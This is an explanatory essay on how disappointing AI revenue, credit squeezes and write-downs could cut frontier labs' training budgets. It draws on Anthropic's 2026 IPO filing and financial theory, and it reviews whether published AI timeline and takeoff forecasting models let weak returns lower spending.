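# How disappointing AI returns could cut training budgets, and whether forecasts of advanced AI miss it

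## How AI revenue and outside money pay for training runs

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems spend billions of dollars a year on compute, the computing power they use to train, test and run their models. How fast that spending grows is one of the main inputs to forecasts of when much more capable AI will arrive. Forecasters use timeline models, which estimate when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and takeoff models, which estimate how fast AI would then reach a much higher one. In many of these models, growing AI revenue or capability raises spending, but weak revenue, a credit squeeze or write-downs (accounting losses on assets worth less than their recorded value) cannot lower it. Whether this omission matters depends on how training runs are funded.

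### What a training run costs

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings until its outputs fit a huge body of text, code and other data. Developers call this stage pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, they train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. They measure the computation in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations on a chip.

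Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn those operations into money with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. The cost estimates are based on an assumed peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35%, and rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million, and a run ten times larger costs about $220 million.

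Developers have kept choosing larger training runs because larger runs have tended to give better models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes much of the progress since 2020 to growth in compute, and estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. The cost per operation falls far more slowly than that, so training gets more expensive. For GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost between about $170 million and $790 million.

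### Where the compute goes

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of the cost of developing it. Developers also pay for experiments at various scales, computer-generated training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%, respectively. These estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but final runs were a small share of R&D compute at each. The training budget that matters for AI progress therefore includes both final runs and the experiments behind them, but not inference, which is running finished models to serve customers.

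The best recent evidence on how developers divide compute between training and inference comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company must publish before first selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), used the filing to put the company's compute bill for the first half of the year at $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least 66%, and free access made up the rest.

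Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, by contrast, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. The OpenAI figures and Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic are based on press reports of internal numbers, some of them projections, so they deserve less trust than the 2026 row.

| Developer and period | Serving customers | R&D compute | Estimate by |
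|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $2 billion | about $5 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion of free access | at least $5.9 billion | Tom's Hardware |

A fair working estimate is that Anthropic's R&D share was half to two-thirds. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that share went to final training runs. If the proportions at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai applied, Anthropic would have spent roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on final runs in the half-year, though this is a large extrapolation from older and mostly much smaller budgets.

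### Who pays

R&D compute brings in no revenue until a model goes on sale. Until then, developers pay for it with money from customers, profitable parent companies, investors, and lenders.

Customers pay by the token (a unit of text about the length of a short word) when their own software calls a model, or by monthly subscription (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure a year before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). OpenAI's run rate, or recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of September, some $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Run rates typically extrapolate from a single month, which critics call imprecise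 or even misleading (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*).

The revenue available for training is what remains after the costs of earning it. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That left nearly $11 billion, enough on paper to cover all its R&D compute, though staff and other costs still resulted in an operating loss. A year earlier it kept 2 cents of each dollar, or some $23 million, while its R&D compute cost at least $1.2 billion.

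Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs draw on the large profits their parent companies make from other businesses. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Google and Meta do not disclose the revenue or profit of their AI research units, so chip counts are a better guide to their scale than dollars. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 1.0 million for Meta's lab. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guesses that their labs use half of that share.

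Investors and lenders cover the costs that revenue doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public by a journalist rather than in an official filing, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and its share sale could raise as much as $100 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The $80.7 billion net loss that made headlines in October is a poor guide to Anthropic's need for cash, because about $72.4 billion of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

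Much of the lending goes to companies that rent hardware to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and from neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. The capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, is therefore largely on other companies' books. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing behind Anthropic's buildout alone.

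These sources of money overlap. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and resell its models. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, received close to half of what OpenAI spent in 2025. Trouble at one of these companies could therefore affect a developer's funding, compute supply and sales at the same time.

### The loop, upwards and downwards

Spending adds compute only after a lead time, the delay between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI estimates lead times of about half a year for a large order of chips, one to two years for a data centre and four to five years for a new chip factory. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Despite these delays, OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

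More compute makes models more capable, and so do better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. Forecasters combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, four times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient gives 12 times the effective compute. Compute also contributes to the gain from algorithms, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better ones.

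More capable models in turn bring in more revenue. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Better models are surely part of the reason, but so is scarcity, since Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. A company's revenue also depends on how its models compare with its competitors'. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's, while noting claims that demand dips in the summer.

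More capable models also raise expectations, which can increase spending long before revenue does. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its revenue run rate was below $9 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure. More spending buys more compute, which leads to more capable models and raises expectations again.

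Epoch AI expects investors to fund growth in stages, watching the returns on one stage before paying for the next. If returns fall short at any stage, a downside loop can begin. Investors put in less or ask for profits sooner, so the developer orders less compute and runs fewer experiments. Its models then improve more slowly, customers have less reason to spend more, and the next round of returns is weaker too.

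*Finance and AI Timelines*, an online essay written when OpenAI was worth $260 billion, argues that in a bear market investors will want profits, companies will move people and resources from research to products, and growth funded by a company's own sales will be much slower. One reader replied that frontier work could continue inside profitable giants such as Google, or with state backing. This is a good reply, and Anthropic's 2026 margins strengthen it, since a developer that can pay for its own compute has less to fear from impatient investors, but OpenAI's 2025 accounts fit the essay's argument better.

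A developer that cuts spending keeps its trained models, its algorithms and any chips it owns, so less money slows the growth of capability but doesn't reverse it. Lead times also delay the slowdown, because computing capacity ordered before a downturn keeps arriving during it. A developer can also protect its largest training runs for a while by moving compute into them from other uses. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training runs growing at the old pace for another year or two after growth in total compute slows.

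### Why fast growth can still disappoint

Investors and lenders judge revenue against what they expected when they committed their money. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue might sign contracts on the assumption that revenue will triple in each of the next two years, to $450 billion. If revenue doubles each year instead, it reaches $200 billion, which is four times where it started but less than half of what the contracts assumed.

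Anthropic must book much of its computing capacity years before it knows how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that its contracts could total up to $807 billion, and that it must pay for those it cannot cancel even if it doesn't use the compute, while many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year.

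That makes the pace of revenue growth important. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and, by media reports, $16.8 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) compares these figures with the company's commitments. The latest increase, 45% in three months, would more than quadruple revenue if that rate lasted a year. Mowshowitz still calls it "not good growth" because revenue had grown nearly 150% the quarter before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances in October. Share prices were falling around the world at the time, so Anthropic's numbers probably explain only part of the cut.

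### Slowdowns, contractions and what a model can represent

Disappointing AI returns can cause a slowdown, in which training budgets grow more slowly, or a contraction, in which they shrink. For example, a budget that went from $10 billion to $30 billion might rise to $40 billion the year after in a slowdown, or drop to $20 billion in a contraction. The next training run can still be larger than the last after a slowdown, but after a contraction it can be larger only if compute has become cheaper or the developer moves money from experiments to training.

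Whether a forecast can show disappointing AI returns cutting training budgets depends on how it treats spending. Exogenous spending is fixed in advance, as in "training spending triples every year until 2030". Endogenous spending is calculated from the forecast's own results, as in "each year's training spending is 40% of the previous year's AI revenue". An endogenous rule like this lowers spending only if revenue in the forecast can fall. If the forecast calculates revenue from capability alone, and capability only ever rises, then revenue and spending never fall.

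## How a revenue shortfall or credit squeeze could cut training budgets

An AI developer pays for new training out of whatever money remains after its existing bills. Take an invented lab that expects $60 billion of revenue next year and plans to raise $30 billion of new capital by selling shares and borrowing. It owes $55 billion for compute that it has already contracted and $10 billion for staff and other costs. That leaves $25 billion for new training compute and research:

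money for new compute and research = revenue + new capital − contracted compute − other costs

If revenue turns out to be $50 billion and the lab can raise only $15 billion, it has $65 billion, just enough to pay its bills.

| Case | Revenue | New capital | Existing bills | Left for new compute and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | $60 billion | $30 billion | $65 billion | $25 billion |
| Only revenue falls short | $50 billion | $30 billion | $65 billion | $15 billion |
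| Only capital falls short | $60 billion | $15 billion | $65 billion | $10 billion |
| Both fall short | $50 billion | $15 billion | $65 billion | $0 |

Revenue is 17% below plan and total funds are 28% below, but the money for new compute and research falls to zero because the lab cannot reduce its other bills. If the lab had contracted only $30 billion of compute and kept the other $25 billion uncommitted, the same shortfall would have halved that money, from $50 billion to $25 billion.

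Even in the worst case, the lab keeps training because the compute it contracted earlier keeps arriving. If half of that compute goes to research, the lab has $27.5 billion of research compute instead of the $52.5 billion it planned. Its research compute would still grow, but more slowly than planned, if it used $20 billion the year before, and would shrink if it used $35 billion.

### Less cash from customers

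A lab loses revenue when customers use its models less or when competition forces it to cut prices. Lower usage at least frees some of the chips that were serving customers, but a price cut doesn't, because the lab processes the same number of tokens for less money. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might have to lower token prices (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

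If a lab has already contracted its chips, its compute bill stays the same when sales fall. Some other costs shrink with sales, such as the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies that resell its models, so a lost dollar of revenue reduces the lab's cash by somewhat less than a dollar.

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab can draw on their parent companies' other profits, but the parents have less and less cash to spare. *Investment Ahead of Revenue* (Goswami, 2026) cites a projection by the research firm CreditSights that capex at the largest cloud companies would reach 94% of their operating cash flow, after dividends and share buybacks, in 2025 and 2026. Unless these companies stop buying back shares, they will have to borrow to fund any further growth in capex that outpaces cash flow.

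### New shares at a lower price

Investors who see weak revenue will pay less for a share of the lab. Suppose they valued the invented lab at $300 billion before it raised money. Raising $30 billion would then give new investors 9.1% of the lab ($30 billion out of $330 billion). If weak revenue halved the valuation to $150 billion, selling the same 9.1% would raise only $15 billion, and raising the full $30 billion would require selling 16.7%.

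The lab's owners might accept a lower share price. The most valuable developers would have to sell only slightly more of the company to raise the same amount. Raising $50 billion takes 2.4% of a company worth $2 trillion and 4.8% of one worth $1 trillion. Anthropic's valuation fell by about half between early reports of its share sale and the price range it set in November 2026. A lower share price alone would do little to cut such a company's training budget. The greater danger is that investors stop buying at any price the owners would accept, or demand profits before they put in more money.

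### Dearer loans

Lenders also respond to weak revenue, and their response can make a downturn worse. Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist set out the standard account of this effect, the "financial accelerator", in a 1994 working paper. Because a lender cannot see everything a borrower knows or does, it has to spend money on checking the borrower, writing protections into the contract and recovering assets after a default. Economists call these expenses agency costs.

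A borrower's net worth, which is what it owns minus what it owes, keeps agency costs down. The owners lose their own money before the lender loses any, so they have good reason to be careful. When revenue disappoints, the chain runs as follows:

1. Profits fall, and the borrower's net worth falls with them.
2. Lenders have less protection, so they charge more or lend less.
3. The borrower invests less, and its suppliers earn less.
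4. Lower investment reduces later profits, which reduces net worth again.

The theory implies a "flight to quality", in which borrowers with high agency costs get a smaller share of credit at the start of a recession and account for more of the fall in activity. Bernanke and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on large and small manufacturing firms. In AI, the borrowers with high agency costs are probably neoclouds and the independent labs, which have short financial records, while Microsoft and Google could probably still borrow. A credit squeeze should therefore cut training budgets most at developers outside the largest companies.

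Interest rates on existing loans show how much lenders already value a guarantee. In August 2026 Epoch AI described a $34.5 billion financing of Google-designed TPU chips for Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders earn 5.75% on the largest protected portion, $24 billion, and 8.5% on the unprotected portion. The unprotected lenders also rank lower for repayment, so Broadcom's promise may account for only part of the 2.75-percentage-point difference. If the whole $24 billion had cost 8.5%, the annual interest would have been $660 million higher. That is expensive, but a developer with Anthropic's revenue could pay it, so a refusal to lend would matter far more than a higher interest rate.

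Another Anthropic contract becomes more expensive if revenue disappoints. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that the holder can exchange for shares) to Broadcom to cover payments on leased equipment. The notes pay 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year, and each $1 billion of notes would convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion. Existing shareholders would bear the cost of that discount, probably after the share price had already fallen.

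### Collateral that loses value

Lenders often ask for collateral, an asset they can take and sell if the borrower doesn't pay. Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, built a model in which lenders cannot force repayment in any other way. Their borrowers are farmers who use land both to grow crops and to secure loans. No farmer can borrow more than the land will be worth when the loan falls due:

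debt × (1 + interest rate) ≤ next period's land price × land held

A bad harvest reduces farmers' net worth, so they buy less land. Weaker demand lowers the price of land, including the land they still hold, which further reduces their net worth and borrowing limit, so they cut back again. Buyers can also foresee that demand will stay weak for years, so the price falls at once by more than one bad harvest would justify. In the basic model, the effect of these expected future falls on the price is the immediate effect divided by the real interest rate, or 20 times the immediate effect at a rate of 5%.

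A neocloud that borrows against its chips is exposed in a similar way. Suppose it has $10 billion of chips and $8 billion of debt, and its lenders allow debt of up to 80% of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 10%, the chips are worth $9 billion and the neocloud's own stake halves to $1 billion. To get back to 80% by selling chips to repay debt, it would have to sell $4 billion worth, nearly half of its chips. If several neoclouds did this at once, prices would fall further.

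Chips differ from land in two ways that should weaken the effect. Factories keep making more of them, and each one is useful for only a few years, so its price cannot reflect decades of expected weakness. A fuller version of Kiyotaki and Moore's model adds an asset that wears out, can be replaced and has no resale value. Firms cannot borrow against this asset, so they borrow less, and a shock does less harm at first but the harm lasts longer. Chips do have a resale value, so they fall somewhere between that asset and land.

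Real lenders may also have no right to demand early repayment just because chip prices fall. In the financing Epoch AI described, Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and the equipment serves as collateral if Anthropic stops paying. Cheaper chips would then mainly affect new loans, such as when a neocloud borrows again or seeks money for a new project. The collateral loop would therefore be slower than in the model, but it would directly affect the growth of computing capacity, which depends on new loans.

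In the model, firms that can still borrow freely take over the land, and total output falls because they use it less productively. Google or Microsoft could likewise buy or rent chips that a failing neocloud gives up. If they used those chips for training and not for their other products, progress would slow less than one would expect from the neocloud's losses.

### Write-downs

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. If it buys $10 billion of chips and assumes they will last five years, it records $2 billion of depreciation a year, so after two years the chips are on its books at $6 billion. By then, better chips may have cut the market price of the older ones to $3.5 billion.

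The company doesn't have to record the difference at once. Under US accounting rules, it first compares the recorded value with the total cash it expects the chips to bring in. If signed leases will bring in $6.5 billion, it records no loss. If a tenant leaves and the expected cash drops to $5 billion, it must write the chips down to $3.5 billion and report a $2.5 billion loss. A large tenant's trouble can therefore force the company to report a fall in value that happened long before. The company could also shorten the chips' expected remaining life from three years to two, which would raise the yearly depreciation charge from $2 billion to $3 billion.

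A write-down takes no cash out of a company that has already paid for its chips, but it can still reduce its future chip purchases. Lower recorded assets can put the company in breach of a loan condition that limits its debt, lenders may assume a lower resale value for the next batch of chips, and shareholders may press managers to buy less. A lab that rents its hardware would face higher rents or fewer available chips, unless the downturn had left so many chips idle that rents fell.

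Analysts disagree about how good chips are as collateral for loans. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes called pledging them "just crazy", but added that chips bring in revenue even as they depreciate. How much a lender could recover also depends on who else could use the chips. UA.News cites Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA, who thinks Google's TPUs would be harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies have systems designed for them.

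### Debt that discourages new investment

Shareholders, as well as lenders, may refuse to invest. The economist Stewart Myers explained why in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). He argued that when a company may be unable to repay its debts, part of the gain from any new investment goes to its existing creditors, a problem known as debt overhang.

Suppose a company owes $100 billion and its assets are worth $80 billion. It could spend $10 billion on a training run that would certainly add $15 billion of value. If shareholders paid for the run, the company would be worth $95 billion, and the creditors would take all of it. The shareholders would get nothing for their $10 billion, so they refuse, and the company misses a net gain of $5 billion. A company that is only at risk of failing has a weaker form of the same problem.

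A contract to pay for compute even if the lab doesn't use it works much like debt here. If investors suspect that their new money would go to Amazon or Broadcom to pay old bills, they have less reason to fund the next model. The usual solution is for creditors to accept less. If they cut the $100 billion they are owed to $83 billion, shareholders would get $12 billion for their $10 billion investment, and creditors would get $83 billion instead of $80 billion. Amazon and Google would have a strong reason to make such a deal with Anthropic because they own part of it and sell it compute. A deal would be harder to arrange with many bondholders.

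Debt overhang matters only for a developer that investors think might fail. According to UA.News, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September 2026, so it was far from that position.

### How supplier financing spreads a shortfall

Companies that sell chips and cloud services also fund their customers. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia committed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to buy millions of Nvidia chips. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at the time that most of the money would go back to Nvidia. Goswami cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that such deals could account for as much as 15% of Nvidia's revenue by 2027, which would leave most of its sales independent of its own investments.

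Goswami argues that if AI revenue disappoints or credit tightens, companies that rely on this kind of financing will be unable to meet their commitments from operating cash, and that trouble at one will spread to others. In the Anthropic deals, for example, investors lend to a company that exists only to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If the lease payments stop, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and it then covers some of what the investors are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion in the $34.5 billion financing.

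A second deal, worth $63 billion and announced in October 2026, sets Broadcom's share differently. UA.News reports that Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price, up to about $43 billion. If $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

Broadcom would probably have to make such payments when it could least afford them, because Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak. Broadcom's orders would then be falling, and the chips would sell for less. The guarantee makes each loan safer, but its value depends on the industry the lenders are worried about. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a Columbia Business School professor cited by UA.News, warns that these guarantees may reduce risk for individual lenders while concentrating it in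 the wider financial system.

The shortfall can then reach labs whose own revenue is fine. A supplier that has just paid out on one customer's guarantee will be less willing to guarantee the next customer's chips. Lenders will also raise rates on similar deals, and a neocloud that loses one large tenant may have to delay data centres it was building for another. Nvidia similarly backs debt for OpenAI's data centres, according to Morningstar, so both leading independent labs depend on this kind of support.

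### What Anthropic owes, and what its customers owe it

Anthropic's filings show how large a lab's fixed spending has become. The version of November 10, 2026 disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, as Observer reports. About half falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint, and some payments run to 2045. Anthropic also estimates another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. The previous version put the total at $895.4 billion, including about $320 billion of purchase commitments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Leases account for most of the rest.

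Anthropic could avoid little of this spending. An earlier draft covered $518 billion of commitments to six partners, about 80% of which was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The main exception is an agreement with xAI for up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice.

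Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Usage-based contracts, which many customers can end at any time, brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services they had not yet received, according to Kahn, a little over 1% of the later commitments figure. Anthropic has begun offering lower token prices to business customers who sign non-cancelable contracts with minimum spending, which would make its revenue more certain but reduce its margin.

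The size of the mismatch depends on the year. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its current revenue, which was about $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Its cash and credit could cover those payments twice over. From late 2027 to 2030, payments would average roughly $120 billion a year if half of the total falls due by then. Compute and infrastructure took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. To keep that share at 58% while paying $120 billion a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $207 billion, three times the current rate.

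Three times is a modest target for a company whose third-quarter revenue was about 12 times the figure a year earlier. But revenue has to stay high for years, and a small shortfall would increase losses by a much larger percentage. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur whom Observer interviewed, calculates that about 4% more revenue would have erased Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026, which implies a loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. If revenue had been 10% lower and costs the same, the loss would have been about $4.6 billion, three and a half times as large.

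OpenAI made commitments even further ahead of its revenue. Goswami counts about $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments that OpenAI announced in 2025, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. Some of those announcements may have been less binding than Anthropic's contracts.

### What a lab would cut first

A lab short of cash can cut only spending it still controls. New orders are easiest to drop, because the lab hasn't signed them. Contracts it can cancel, such as Anthropic's with xAI, come next. Staff costs are smaller and slower to cut, and losing researchers would hurt the lab's next models.

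Cancelling experiments on compute that the lab has already paid for would save almost nothing. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, shared between research and customers. If demand is strong, Anthropic can sell research capacity to customers, which raises cash but leaves less compute for training. If customers leave, it can't do this, and the spare capacity may go to research until the compute contracts end.

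Anthropic buys compute so far ahead that dropping an order at the end of 2026 would mostly reduce the compute available in 2028. Rented capacity with short contracts would disappear sooner. A forecast that assumes spending buys compute immediately would put the effect too early. It would also miss that a lab cannot quickly undo the decision when revenue recovers.

If training budgets shrank, companies would probably cut experiments before final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so cutting the rest by a tenth would have saved nearly as much as cancelling every final run, and the company would still have had a new model to sell. But fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress, so part of the damage would appear one or two model generations later.

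Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason to expect labs that are short of money to cut research before they cut service to customers. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that returns to training compute are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute brings a similar gain. A lab that spends $70 billion on research instead of $50 billion gets only 1.4 times the compute and a slightly better model. The lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. He was describing labs that already spend at that scale. He also said that a lab that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers, so his argument supports trimming research well before ending it.

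### How fear of a shortfall limits purchases beforehand

Labs also limit their compute purchases before any revenue shortfall or credit squeeze occurs. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he expected AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses" within one to three years. Amodei answered that he was much less sure how quickly such systems would earn money. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow in one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

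He said Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion, annualised, at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Because data centres have long lead times, Anthropic would have to commit to that much compute long before it saw the revenue. If it did, and revenue reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt", a remark Fortune (2026) also quoted. Growth of fivefold a year instead of tenfold would have the same result. So Anthropic chose to buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, and accepted that it might be unable to serve all its customers.

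Patel objected that a competitor that bought $1 trillion of compute would pull ahead. Amodei replied that the gain over spending $300 billion was limited, that the competitor might go bankrupt first, and that the industry couldn't produce the largest amounts Patel had in mind. Amodei had reasons to present Anthropic as careful, and he said some of its competitors didn't seem to understand the risks they were taking. But the company's later results fit his account. Tenfold growth from January would have put annualized revenue at about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter. It was actually about $68 billion, and Anthropic still had more demand than it could serve.

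This kind of caution lowers spending even when revenue grows faster than planned. It also makes a later forced cut less likely, because a lab that has signed fewer contracts has more money left when revenue falls short. The invented lab would have been in that position if it had contracted for $30 billion of compute instead of $55 billion.

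## What forecasting models assume about spending

A forecast can include cuts like these only if its equations let weak returns lower spending. None of six published models of AI progress fully allows this. Three let success raise spending, and the other three fix spending in advance, regardless of returns. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, comes closest because its investor can cut spending, but returns in the model never fall short of what that investor expects.

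### Why spending might level off in a forecast

Spending can level off in a forecast for reasons other than weak returns. In the earlier example of a training budget that triples from $10 billion to $30 billion, the forecaster may have decided beforehand that growth will slow after that (a planned slowdown) or that the budget can never exceed $100 billion (a ceiling). The model is responding to weak returns only if spending levels off because investors in the model see that revenue is, say, half what they expected and put in less money.

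| Reason | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned slowdown | $10 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion |
| Ceiling of $100 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion | $100 billion |
| Response to weak revenue | $10 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion |

Halving the revenue in a model and running it again shows whether its training budgets depend on revenue. With a planned slowdown or a ceiling, the budgets don't change. A planned slowdown can still be a sensible allowance for trouble. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, for instance, adds a year of delay for each tenfold increase in a developer's compute, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker have studied AI progress under slower compute growth. But a planned slowdown cannot represent slow progress reducing funding, which then slows progress further.

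### Spending paths fixed in advance

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. The report then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute:

affordable training compute = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar

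Cotra set the spending path in advance. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, an online essay that compares Cotra's inputs with other forecasters', spending on the largest training run is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until 2040. Growth then slows until spending reaches a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. From then on, spending grows with GDP at 3% a year. Doubling every two years would bring the largest run to about $180 billion in 2040. The ceiling would be $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy.

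Cotra's spending path includes a planned slowdown and a ceiling, but AI revenue is not an input, so neither a boom nor a bust in revenue would change spending. Spending could fall only if GDP fell, and Cotra assumed steady GDP growth. The starting level was a fairly good guess, though Epoch AI's range for the cost of GPT-4.5 is entirely below it.

Cotra used the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as guides to how much a society might spend on one technology. Both budgets shrank once the projects had met their goals, but Cotra's spending ceiling keeps rising with GDP. The essay objects that this spending path also assumes a clear incentive to build transformative AI. It treats the path as an upper bound, not a median estimate, because investors might not see the payoff so clearly. The objection is fair, and it is stronger after a revenue shortfall, which gives investors new reasons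 to doubt the payoff.

Epoch AI's later Direct Approach model has a similar structure, but it uses scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and performance, to estimate the compute needed. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the default inputs extrapolate historical trends and give a median arrival date of 2036 for transformative AI. Epoch AI's staff did not present those defaults as their overall view. Because the default spending path follows a historical trend, weak returns cannot lower it.

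The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more detailed model but also feeds compute into it as a fixed series. The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group wrote that growth in compute and other inputs may soon slow as developers reach limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy. This slowdown is set in advance, and although investment is one of the limits, the group gives no rule that would make it depend on what AI earns.

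The model has a strong upward loop through research instead of money. More capable AI speeds up software research, which produces still more capable AI with the same stock of compute. In most of the group's simulations, software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI, so a mistake in the compute path would affect the dates less than in Cotra's model. It would still matter, because the group expects a shortage of compute for experiments to limit the gains from automated coding.

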